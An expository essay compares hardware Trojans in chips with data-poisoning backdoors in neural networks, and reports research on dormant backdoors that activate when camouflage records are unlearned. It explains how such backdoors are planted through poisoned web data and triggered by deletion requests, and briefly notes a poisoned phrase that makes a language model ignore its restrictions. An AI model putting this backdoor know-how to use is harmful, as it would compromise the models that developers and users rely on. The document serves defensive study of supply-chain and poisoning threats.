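# Hardware Trojan defences as a precedent for detecting backdoors planted in neural network training data

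## What are hardware Trojans and data-poisoning backdoors?

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a computer chip during its design or manufacture that does nothing until a rare condition occurs. A data-poisoning backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. The attacker plants the behaviour by secretly adding harmful records to those examples. In both cases, the product works normally for almost everyone but misbehaves for the person who knows the trigger.

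### A Trojan in a small circuit

Inside a chip, logic gates pass signals to one another along wires, and at any moment each wire carries either a 0 or a 1. *MERO*, a paper on chip testing by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, illustrates a simple Trojan. An attacker adds a few gates that read three signals in a circuit, a, b and c, and put the wrong value on a fourth signal, S, whenever a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. For the other seven combinations of a, b and c, S has the value the designer intended.

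The condition that activates the Trojan (here 0, 1, 1) is its trigger, and the effect it then has (here, corrupting S) is its payload. Payloads can be much worse than one wrong bit. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity agency, lists leaked information and complete shutdown among them. It also includes intent in the definition of a Trojan, since the same fault is just a defect if it arises by accident.

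A sensible attacker picks signals that seldom take the required values. If a is 0 only one per cent of the time, b and c are each 1 only one per cent of the time, and the three vary independently, the trigger has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Even then, a tester can see the wrong value on S only if it travels through the rest of the circuit to an output. Adding memory makes the trigger rarer still. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a small counter advances when a = 1 and b = 0 on a tick of the chip's clock, and S goes wrong only when the counter reaches a set number. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, say that triggers often need one state in 2<sup>64</sup>. A tester who tried a billion states a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

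Engineers write factory tests to catch manufacturing defects, and Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, warn that these tests may never activate a Trojan. No software patch can repair silicon, so the remedy for a Trojan that gets through is a recall.

### A backdoor in an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) includes a plain version of the attack among its experiments. The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes. The trigger is a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard patch in the top left corner, and the attacker's chosen class is "airplane". For every hundred clean pictures in the training set, the attacker adds one with the patch and the label "airplane", whatever it shows.

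Putting harmful records into a training set like this is called data poisoning. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels as closely as they can. The poisoned pictures have only the patch in common, so the network learns to treat it as a sign of an airplane, along with the features of real airplanes. It then classifies a patched frog or truck as an airplane. The backdoor is this hidden behaviour, which appears only when the trigger, here the patch, is in the input. In symbols, if f is the trained network, x a picture with true label y, and Δ the patch, then f(x) = y for most ordinary pictures but f(x + Δ) = "airplane".

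Two percentages describe how well the attack worked. Benign accuracy is the share of unpatched pictures that the network labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of patched pictures that it gives the attacker's label. If a tester puts the patch on 1,000 pictures of things other than airplanes and the network labels 980 of them "airplane", the attack success rate is 98 per cent. Alam and colleagues measured a benign accuracy of about 83 per cent and an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

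A backdoor can leave a network's benign accuracy almost unchanged, so measuring that accuracy may not reveal it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced these attacks on image classifiers, trained networks to recognise American traffic signs. Their clean network averaged 90.0 per cent on clean pictures. A network backdoored with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as its trigger averaged 89.3 per cent, and it classified 90.3 per cent of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, the backdoored network scored 90.2 per cent on clean pictures, slightly higher than the clean network. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

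Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor in *BadNets* by poisoning the training set, but their attacker controls the whole training process, which is more power than a data contributor has. A hardware Trojan consists of added or altered gates, which an inspector could in principle find under a microscope. *BadNets* notes that the buyer of a neural network usually fixes its architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to recognise the patch and has to encode that recognition in the ordinary weights.

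Neither attack has a confirmed victim. In 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no proven hardware Trojan outside the laboratory. Their closest example is a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike, but the claim that a Trojan was involved is speculation. They add that a company that found a Trojan might well keep quiet. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a research programme at the US intelligence community's research agency, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues say they know of no proven case of hidden triggers in neural networks outside the laboratory either. Nearly all the evidence in both fields therefore comes from attacks that researchers built, and these might differ from a real attacker's.

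### From design to finished chip

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. A design house combines its own work with ready-made blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms, and the vendor of a block can build a Trojan into it. The design house is best placed to notice, because it can inspect and simulate the design before manufacture, but it did not write the block and may have no clean copy to compare it with. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) describes such Trojans as "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to find with traditional tests.

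The design house's own staff are a danger too. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious designer the strongest adversary, because a designer knows which conditions inside the circuit are rare. They score the threat at 10 when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. These scores rank the threats by judgement rather than measurement.

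Design tools then turn the description of the circuit into a list of gates, and the list into a layout, the geometric plan the factory follows. A corrupted tool could add gates along the way, and so could the supplier of the cell library, the catalogue of standard gate designs that the tools use. The design house can check the list of gates against its own description, but Saravanan and colleagues point out that a Trojan inside a library cell leaves that list unchanged.

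The layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Most design houses depend on foundries because advanced factories cost too much to own, according to Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They also stress that an attack at this stage needs few people. One employee with access to the files, or an outsider who intercepts them, can swap one standard cell for another, and the production line will make the altered chip as usual. Only checks on finished chips can reveal the swap. The design house can photograph a chip's structures with an electron microscope and compare them with the layout, but preparing the chip destroys it, so the inspector examines a few samples and must infer the rest. Electrical measurements leave the chip intact, but no two chips are quite alike, and *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion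 Circuits* (2023) notes that this natural variation can hide a foundry's Trojan.

After the foundry, the bare chip is packaged, which gives it a casing and pins, and then tested. Sources disagree about whether an attacker can still insert a Trojan at these stages. Rekhi and colleagues hold that insertion is possible only before packaging. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's side, also counts attacks during testing and distribution. Rambus, a chip-technology company, reports that guidance from the US National Security Agency in August 2026 covers possible compromise through packaging and delivery. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a Trojan. Someone who handles finished parts can substitute a different part, and *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) treats counterfeits as a separate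 problem. The tester's importance is less disputed. Testing is the last good chance to catch a compromised chip before it reaches customers, and a dishonest or careless tester lets it through.

### From web page to trained network

Training records come from contributors or from web pages that weren't written as training data. Where a company gathers data from its users, as in Alam and colleagues' scenario, any legitimate user can be the attacker. On the open web, an attacker only needs to control a page at the right moment, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Developers get Wikipedia as periodic snapshots, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even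 if an editor corrects the live page an hour later.

The next stage is collection. The collector chooses what goes into the dataset and could add records of its own. It is also the first party able to see the dataset as a whole, so it might notice a thousand similar uploads from one account, but nobody can check every record in a web-scale dataset. A chip designer has a contract with each vendor of blocks, while a data collector may scrape pages written by millions of people with whom it has no dealings.

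Labellers then attach an answer to each picture. A dishonest labeller can plant a backdoor using false labels alone, without editing any pictures. Reese and colleagues describe such backdoors, whose trigger is something already in the scene, such as a red car. An honest labeller is well placed to notice a frog labelled "airplane", but this doesn't protect against clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct and no single picture looks suspicious.

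Anyone who runs the storage servers or breaks into them can alter the records. The owner can detect this by computing a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, when each file arrives and later checking that the file still matches it. Checksums can't detect a record that was already bad when it arrived, because they were computed from the bad data.

Finally, the people who train the network can tamper with the data, the settings or the weights. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged model training. Whoever evaluates the finished network may notice the tampering, but testing on clean pictures measures benign accuracy, which can reveal very little about tampering, as the traffic-sign figures show.

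Inspectors of both chips and training data also use provenance and golden references. Provenance is a record of where a component or a data record came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Chip companies want more of it. At a workshop in April 2025, industry participants named traceability as their top goal for both the short and the long term, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute. A golden reference is a chip, design or model that the inspector trusts to be clean and compares with a suspect one. For example, Dorschel and colleagues compare a chip's layout with their microscope images.

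### Machine unlearning

Unlike a chip's circuitry, which stays as the foundry made it, a trained network can be changed after release, for example because someone wants their data removed.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training set. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure is Forgetting*, trace much of the demand for it to two privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which allow people to request the deletion of their personal information. In their view, erasing the stored record is not enough, because the record still influences the model. Developers may also want to remove records for other reasons, such as when they are mislabelled or outdated.

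Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of a system without the deleted records. Retraining from scratch is the simplest way, but for a large model it is often too expensive to be practical. To reduce the expense, the developer can divide the training set into separate pieces and train a model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the model whose piece held the record. With a million records in twenty equal pieces, removing one record requires training on about 50,000 records instead of a million.

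Approximate unlearning aims to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted records, using less computation than retraining but with no guarantee of success. Some methods estimate how far the deleted records moved the model's weights and reverse that movement. Others train a new "student" model to copy the old one while leaving out what the old one learned from the deleted records.

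That target can be met even if the remaining records are poisoned. Alam and colleagues, and more recently *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), describe dormant backdoors, which have a low attack success rate at release and become active once the developer unlearns certain training records. The attacker can request the deletion through what looks like an ordinary privacy request. A test at release may miss the backdoor because the model hardly misbehaves yet, but the developer has held the records responsible since collection. The question is whether controls on collected data can catch such a backdoor before unlearning activates it.

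## How far does the classification of hardware Trojans fit poisoned datasets?

Chip researchers sort hardware Trojans into classes so they can say which ones a given defence would catch. If the same classes fit poisoned datasets, people who collect data could use them to find gaps in their defences. The classes fit the records in a dataset fairly well, but fit the network trained on those records much less well.

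### How chip researchers sort Trojans

The simplest scheme divides a Trojan into its trigger and its payload. Whitten and colleagues still call this the standard taxonomy in 2026, and in their version either part can be digital or analogue. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* describes a more detailed scheme, which sorts Trojans by their physical form, what activates them and what they do. This scheme was meant to let researchers at least try a detection method on each type of Trojan, because the industry had no agreed measure of how well such methods worked.

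Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* has five main axes: insertion phase, level of abstraction, activation mechanism, effect and location. The Trust-Hub website gives researchers circuits containing known Trojans, so its classes describe Trojans that researchers thought of, and real attackers may devise others. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) note in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that Trust-Hub's circuits have at most tens of thousands of gates, while modern chips have tens of millions or more. They tested representative machine-learning detectors on larger circuits of their own, and the detectors failed to find the Trojans.

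### How the word "Trojan" reached neural networks

Researchers were applying the word "Trojan" to neural networks by 2017. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) consider a company that buys a trained network from a vendor, much as a chip designer buys a ready-made block of circuitry. In their example, the network recognises faces for an access control system, and the vendor has secretly trained it to also accept a spy's face. They call this hidden function a neural Trojan and compare it with a hardware Trojan because ordinary testing is likely to miss either one.

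The word "Trojan" has since become less precise. The documentation of TrojAI, the research programme on which Reese and colleagues reported, uses "Trojan", "backdoor" and "trapdoor" as names for one attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a Trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but add that the word can be interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", their term for the trigger. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) keeps the older meaning, a malicious change to hardware, in this case one intended to disrupt a neural network.

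The meaning of "data poisoning" also varies. Liu and colleagues, like the TrojAI documentation, use the term for attacks that worsen a network's general performance, and contrast these with Trojans. Vassilev and colleagues count backdoors as one kind of poisoning.

Liu and colleagues compare the general properties of the two attacks but do not go through the axes of the chip classification. No other published work seems to apply those axes to datasets, so the last column of the table below is a new proposal.

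| Axis | Classes of hardware Trojan | What it helps a defender decide | Counterpart in a poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Specification, design, fabrication, testing, assembly | When to check | Contribution, collection, labelling, storage, training |
| Level of abstraction | System, development environment, register-transfer, gate, layout, physical | Which description of the chip to inspect | Mix of sources, processing software, whole record, label, pixels |
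| Activation mechanism | Always on; internal trigger (time or physical condition); external trigger (user input or another component) | Which conditions to create in a test | A trigger in the input; for a dormant backdoor, a deletion as well |
| Effect | Changed function, worse performance, leaked information, denial of service | Which symptoms to look for | A chosen wrong answer, lower accuracy, leaked facts about the training data, an unusable model |
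| Location | Processor, memory, input/output, power supply, clock | Where to look | The source, class or file that holds the poisoned records |

### The axes one by one

The insertion phase matters to a defender because a check can find only tampering that has already happened. A search for odd labels on the day the labellers finish will miss a record that someone swaps in storage a week later. Trust-Hub counts testing as a phase because a dishonest tester can hide an existing Trojan, and a dishonest employee who screens incoming records could similarly hide poisoned ones.

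The list of phases for chips ends at assembly, but the owner of a dataset may add and delete records for years, and attackers have already exploited this. Vassilev and colleagues recount how users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within a day of its release in 2016, and how spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In both cases the attackers made their harmful examples after the model's release and relied on later updates to include them. Vassilev and colleagues mention no hidden trigger in either case, but the cases suggest that datasets need a further phase, maintenance, which would include unlearning. The nearest equivalent in hardware is a chip whose owner can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture, and Tehranipoor and Koushanfar count malicious changes to its configuration file as Trojans.

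Engineers describe the same chip at several levels of abstraction: as large modules, as operations on stored values, as a list of gates, and as shapes with exact dimensions. According to Trust-Hub, an attacker who works with the modules can reach only the connections between them, while one who can edit the description of the operations can change anything a module does. A dataset also has levels. Someone could flood it with pictures from one source, replace whole records, change only the labels, or change only some pixels. A person checking the pictures can spot a wrong label but would miss a trigger hidden by steganography (concealing a message inside something innocent), which Vassilev and colleagues list among the methods researchers have used. An attacker could also tamper with the software that downloads and prepares the pictures, which corresponds to the chip's development environment.

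But this axis fits only loosely. The levels of a chip are translations of one another, so engineers can check whether two of them agree. Popryho and colleagues used software to prove that an altered list of gates behaved exactly like the original while the trigger was inactive. No software translates a plan for a dataset into photographs, so a collector has no higher-level description to check the pixels against.

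Most backdoors fall into one class of activation mechanism, an external trigger in the user's input. The TrojAI documentation also allows for a trigger that occurs naturally, provided the attacker knows when it will be present. This is closer to a Trojan that responds to temperature. An image classifier has no clock, so it has no obvious equivalent of a Trojan that activates after a set time. The counterpart of an always-on Trojan is poisoning that lowers accuracy on all inputs. It has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues say developers can usually detect it from the fall in accuracy.

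The effect classes apply easily to poisoned datasets because they describe the harm to the user, not its mechanism. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a poisoned intrusion detector lets through any network traffic carrying the attacker's trigger, which is a change in function. In an example from the TrojAI documentation, a program that plays a boxing game starts taking punches when the trigger appears, which is a loss of performance. Language models add an effect with no clear equivalent in the chip classes. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a model ignores its restrictions whenever a user includes a poisoned phrase.

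Classifying by location works well while the poison is still a set of records. Each record has a file name, a class and perhaps a known contributor, and in the airplane attack every patched picture is in the airplane class. Some defences depend on records having a location. They train on separate pieces of the dataset, as some exact unlearning does, so that poison in one piece has a limited influence on the combined result. Once a network has learned from the records, the backdoor no longer has this kind of location.

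Trust-Hub has a sixth axis, physical characteristic, which includes a Trojan's size. The counterpart in a dataset is the number of poisoned records. Chakraborty and colleagues say that measuring a chip's power or delay works better on large Trojans, such as those that occupy more than 0.1 per cent of the circuit's area. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues say that screening a training set works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it.

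### Comparison with NIST's categories

In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on image classifiers and other predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage of learning is a coarse version of the insertion phase in the hardware classification. The goals are making a system unavailable, making it give wrong answers and extracting private information, which cover most of the effects listed for chips. Capabilities overlap a little with levels of abstraction, since they distinguish control of the training data from control of the labels or the source code. The attacker's knowledge has no counterpart in the hardware classification, and the NIST taxonomy doesn't classify attacks by activation or location.

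NIST's categories mainly describe the attacker, while the chip categories mainly describe what the attacker altered. A collector with a suspicious dataset can examine the data but may know nothing about who altered it, so the chip categories, especially activation, are a useful addition.

Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. A dormant backdoor also requires somebody to delete the right records. None of the six attacker capabilities they list for predictive models covers deletion, and they discuss machine unlearning as a way to protect privacy. A developer who worked through their list could easily overlook deletion requests as a route of attack. With the activation axis of the hardware Trojan classification, the developer would at least have to ask what must happen before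 a backdoor does any harm.

### Combinational and sequential Trojans

A circuit is combinational if its output depends only on its present inputs. A sequential circuit has memory, so its output can also depend on earlier inputs. The same terms apply to Trojans. The earlier example that activates when three signals take the right values at once is combinational, and the one with a counter is sequential.

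In symbols, let x<sub>t</sub> be the circuit's signals at time t. A combinational Trojan is active whenever x<sub>t</sub> meets a fixed condition. A sequential Trojan also has a stored state, s<sub>t</sub>, and a rule g that updates it:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = g(s<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

The Trojan activates when the state reaches a particular value. Chakraborty and colleagues use a three-bit counter, which has eight possible states, so eight occurrences of the counted condition are enough to activate the Trojan, however far apart they are. Popryho and colleagues include other sequential triggers in their collection. One requires the circuit to pass through a rare sequence of three states, and another activates when an expected event has not happened for a long time.

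An ordinary backdoor is like a combinational Trojan in that its response depends only on the current input. The weights, θ, stay fixed after training, so the network's answer to a patched picture, f<sub>θ</sub>(x + Δ), does not depend on how many patched pictures came before it.

A dormant backdoor is more like a sequential Trojan, with the weights as the stored state. At release the weights are θ<sub>0</sub>, and f<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(x + Δ) is usually the correct label. Unlearning changes the weights to θ<sub>1</sub>, and f<sub>θ<sub>1</sub></sub>(x + Δ) is then usually the attacker's label. The attack therefore requires unlearning first and then the patch. However many patches a tester tries on the released network, the weights remain θ<sub>0</sub>, just as resetting a chip after every input keeps a Trojan's counter from advancing far enough to trigger it.

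For a data collector, the sequential class is the better guide, because the collector's system includes the stored records and the procedure for answering deletion requests as well as the network. An outsider can change the state of that system by sending a deletion request, much as an outsider can advance a counter on a chip by sending the right inputs. The comparison fails if the system is the network alone. A counter advances as part of the chip's normal operation, whereas unlearning produces a new set of weights, which looks more like manufacturing a second chip than changing the state of the first.

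The comparison is still imperfect. The developer has to carry out the unlearning and so can examine the network before and after, whereas the owner of a chip in use cannot examine it between two ticks of its clock. On the other hand, the three-bit counter has only eight states to check, while a dataset of just 1,000 records has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations of deleted and remaining records, too many for anyone to test the network that would result from each.

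### Where the likeness fails

The trigger of a digital Trojan is a piece of logic whose condition is either met or not, and the gates that check it have a definite place on the chip. A backdoor is a statistical association spread over many weights, which the network may also need for ordinary pictures. It can also be partly present, which has no equivalent in a digital circuit. Liu and colleagues began with networks in which the trigger worked more than 99 per cent of the time. After further training on legitimate data, it worked less than 6 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 98 to 96 per cent. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem, because some of the weakness may remain.

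There are exceptions among both hardware Trojans and backdoors. Trust-Hub includes Trojans that add no logic and consist only of altered wire thicknesses or similar changes. Some backdoors are changes to a network's structure, so they have a location. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing hardware Trojan detection could find malicious functions built into a network's structure or circuitry. This is little help against poisoned data, because someone who can only contribute records cannot change the structure.

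Chips also have specifications. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar define an authentic chip as one that performs the functions its designers intended and nothing more, and they propose checking finished chips against the original specification. "Nothing more" is hard to define for an image classifier. No document gives the right label for every possible picture, which is why the developer used machine learning. The nearest thing to a specification is the training set, which the attacker has altered. Liu and colleagues add that users expect a neural network to make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer alone is not a sign of malice. They also point out that buyers of a network have no golden reference, because they could not have built the network independently.

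This difference is smaller than it appears. Popryho and colleagues note that a chip may also lack a golden reference, and that writing a complete specification takes considerable effort. A collector that trains its own network also has an advantage over the buyer Liu and colleagues describe, because it could train a second network on records it trusts and compare the two. It would need enough trusted records, and the comparison would be rough because training involves chance, so even two clean networks would differ.

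The most awkward difference is that networks acquire trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" Trojans. If most of the cows in a training set are standing on grass, the network may learn to recognise cows by the grass, and an attacker who notices this can exploit it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Chips also have accidental faults, but extra gates that compare three rare signals are hard to explain as an accident.

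A small patch in the corner of every airplane picture is much easier to explain innocently. Suppose that many of the pictures came from one airport's camera, which prints a logo in the corner. The network could learn to treat the logo as a sign of an airplane, just as it learned to treat the attacker's checkerboard as one. An investigator could not tell from the weights whether anyone had intended this, and would have to check the records for where the pictures came from and who put the mark on them.

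## How can a backdoor stay inactive until training data are deleted?

A dormant backdoor depends on two groups of records in the training set. One group trains the network to connect the trigger with the attacker's chosen label, as in an ordinary poisoning attack. The other group, the camouflage records, weakens that connection. While both groups are present, the network usually gives a picture containing the trigger its correct label. If the developer makes the network unlearn the camouflage records, only the first group still influences the network, and the trigger starts to work.

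The camouflage records belong to the attacker, who can have them removed with an ordinary privacy request and choose when to send it. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the idea, describes a hypothetical social media platform that uses a classifier to block inappropriate pictures. An attacker prepares the classifier to let through one damaging picture of a politician, then sends the deletion request shortly before an election.

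### What the deletion changes

Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest total loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Let D be the clean records, P the poisoned records that teach the association, and C the camouflage records. The total loss is then

L(θ) = L<sub>D</sub>(θ) + L<sub>P</sub>(θ) + L<sub>C</sub>(θ)

Suppose that L<sub>P</sub> and L<sub>C</sub> add up to the same number for all weights. Together they would not affect which weights are best, and training would produce the same network as D alone. Deleting C leaves L<sub>D</sub> + L<sub>P</sub>, the total loss for an ordinary poisoned dataset. Di and colleagues show that the two groups can cancel exactly in a simple model with two classes. In a deep network they cancel only roughly, so a dormant backdoor usually still works on some triggered inputs.

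A backdoor can activate gradually as records are deleted. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, deleted the camouflage records in ten equal batches and retrained the network from scratch after each one. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in the airplane example, the attack success rate was 0.45 per cent at the start, 5 per cent after half the deletions and 78 per cent after all of them. On average across four datasets, the first half of the deletions raised the rate by about 10 percentage points and the second half raised it by 72. Even a developer who tested the network with the right trigger would have seen little change after the first few deletion requests.

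### Why exact unlearning does not help

Exact unlearning can activate the backdoor even though it guarantees that the deleted records have no remaining influence. The developer trained on D, P and C together, so exactly unlearning C must produce a network that training on D and P alone would have produced. Since P is poisoned, that network has a backdoor. The unlearning has still worked correctly, and an auditor who checked that no trace of the deleted records remained would be right to approve the unlearning.

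Zhang and colleagues found that the attack was harder but still worked when the developer had divided the training set to reduce the computation needed for retraining.

In theory, approximate unlearning should also activate the backdoor if it imitates retraining well. Di and colleagues therefore tested mainly on full retraining, and expected their attack to work on any effective substitute.

*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) tests a related case, in which a developer has found only some of the poisoned records. Retraining without those records removed about 41 per cent of the poison's effect, because the new network learned the trigger again from the undiscovered ones. A method designed to neutralise the trigger itself removed about 94 per cent. Privacy law gives a developer a reason to want a network that faithfully reflects the remaining data, which is the wrong goal when those data are poisoned.

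A developer could activate a dormant backdoor even without an unlearning method. If it deletes the stored records before its next routine retraining, the new network will learn from D and P alone.

### What the attacker has to know

Published versions of the attack differ in how much access they assume. In 2023, Di and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture and could obtain gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Their attack had no trigger, since it aimed to make the network mislabel one chosen picture. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the network or anyone else's data, and could only contribute records and ask for their deletion.

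Two papers followed in 2024. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, assumes that the attacker knows the unlearning method and either has full knowledge of the network or can only query it. *UBA-Inf*, by Huang, Mao and Zhong, assumes that the attacker cannot see inside the network but has similar data and a substitute network on which to prepare the records.

In 2025, Alam and colleagues described an attack that, like the one in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, needs no access to the network and no extra data. They argue that this matters for companies such as Clearview AI, which trains facial recognition software on pictures from the public web but does not let the public use it. An outsider might get pictures into the training set without being able to query the network.

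The attack in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, from July 2026, again requires similar data and a substitute network. But every record the attacker submits is correctly labelled, and the attacker asks to delete only records it submitted. A collector would therefore not detect the attack by looking for wrong labels or by checking that people are deleting their own data.

The first of two attacks by Liu, Wang and colleagues doesn't fit the picture of two opposing groups, because it uses no poisoned records. The attacker contributes honest records, then works out which of them to delete and which trigger to use afterwards, so that the unlearning itself creates a backdoor. With one approximate unlearning method on CIFAR-10, an attacker who had supplied a tenth of the training set reached an attack success rate of 72 per cent. Deleting random records instead gave 2 per cent. Inspecting the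 records at collection could not have prevented this, because they contained nothing malicious.

Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) describe an intermediate variant in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*. They plant a weak signal across several classes and strengthen it by having the developer unlearn clean records. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* objects that this can mean deleting records the attacker never submitted, which a careful developer would refuse to do.

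### Results before and after deletion

*ReVeil*, by Alam and colleagues, tested its attack on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It tried four types of trigger on each, including the checkerboard patch, used only exact unlearning, and averaged every result over five runs. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, averaged across the four triggers.

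| Dataset | Without camouflage records | With camouflage records | After unlearning the camouflage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06 | 17.89 | 99.31 |
| GTSRB | 97.56 | 6.62 | 96.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65 | 9.24 | 93.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.96 | 11.57 | 95.23 |

If exact unlearning works, the last column should match the first, since both describe networks that learned only from the clean and poisoned records. The two columns agree to within two percentage points on every dataset. The middle column is well above zero, though. On CIFAR-10, a network with a dormant backdoor still gave the attacker's label to more than one in six triggered pictures, a signal that a detector could look for.

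As with an ordinary backdoor, a developer would have learned very little from benign accuracy. Across all the experiments, it was about 1.3 points lower with the camouflage records than without them, and about 1.4 points lower after they were unlearned. The exception was a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture, which lowered benign accuracy by about 3.5 points after unlearning.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* adds two approximate methods, First-Order and PUMA. First-Order changes the network's weights in the direction that increases its loss on the deleted records. PUMA estimates the influence of those records and compensates by giving the remaining ones different weight. The exact method, SISA, relies on a divided training set. ImageNet-10 is a set of larger pictures in ten classes. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

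| Dataset | Unlearning method | Attack success rate, before → after | Benign accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SISA (exact) | 8.91 → 89.01 | 91.39 → 90.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | PUMA (approximate) | 13.74 → 86.99 | 93.38 → 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | First-Order (approximate) | 12.67 → 87.87 | 93.35 → 83.24 |
| ImageNet-10 | SISA (exact) | 10.67 → 80.30 | 80.34 → 80.08 |
| ImageNet-10 | PUMA (approximate) | 13.80 → 80.74 | 83.58 → 70.08 |
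| ImageNet-10 | First-Order (approximate) | 14.35 → 82.13 | 83.21 → 76.50 |

The backdoor became active in every case, but the approximate unlearning methods also lowered benign accuracy by 7 to 14 points. A developer who saw such a large drop might well refuse to release the network. The trigger may also work afterwards only because unlearning degraded the network overall.

The researchers tested whether general damage to the network creates the backdoor, using First-Order unlearning on CIFAR-10. They unlearned the same number of randomly chosen clean records from a clean network. Benign accuracy fell from 93.68 to 86.29 per cent, so most of the damage comes from the unlearning method, whatever the records contain. The attack success rate rose only from 3.93 to 7.29 per cent, so general damage does not create the backdoor.

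Unlearning clean records can, however, strengthen an existing backdoor. In a backdoored network trained without camouflage records, unlearning random clean records raised the attack success rate from 60.72 to 83.64 per cent. The dormant network had a different control, the unaltered originals of the camouflage pictures. Unlearning these raised the rate from 12.67 to 36.78 per cent, while unlearning the camouflage records themselves raised it to 87.87 per cent.

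So about a third of the rise happened without the developer unlearning any camouflage records. Removing the camouflage is still the main cause, but it isn't the only one when the unlearning method is approximate. The originals closely resemble the camouflage pictures, and the researchers did not test unlearning random records on the dormant network, so it is unclear whether ordinary users' deletion requests could partly activate a dormant backdoor by accident.

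### How strong is the evidence?

All these networks are small image classifiers, and some are not very accurate. Alam and colleagues' networks correctly classified about 83 per cent of clean images from CIFAR-10 and 63 per cent from Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers did not test approximate unlearning, although they expected their attack to work with it.

Huang and colleagues partly filled these gaps by using a stronger CIFAR-10 network, with a benign accuracy of 93 per cent. Full retraining without the camouflage records raised the attack success rate from 22 to 100 per cent and left benign accuracy almost unchanged, so the effect also occurs in stronger networks. Approximate unlearning methods could raise the rate above 80 per cent while benign accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent. When they made one method gentle enough that removing clean records did almost no harm, removing the camouflage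 records still raised the attack success rate to about 70 per cent.

The attack sometimes fails. One of the four kinds of backdoor that Huang and colleagues tested reached an attack success rate of only 5 per cent on traffic signs, even after full retraining. They blame the underlying backdoor and point out that an attacker could choose another. Their method also did less well when *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* adapted it for comparison, reaching only 54 per cent after First-Order unlearning on CIFAR-10. These differences matter less for exact unlearning, where the outcome follows from what is left in the training set, than for approximate unlearning, where it depends on the method and its settings.

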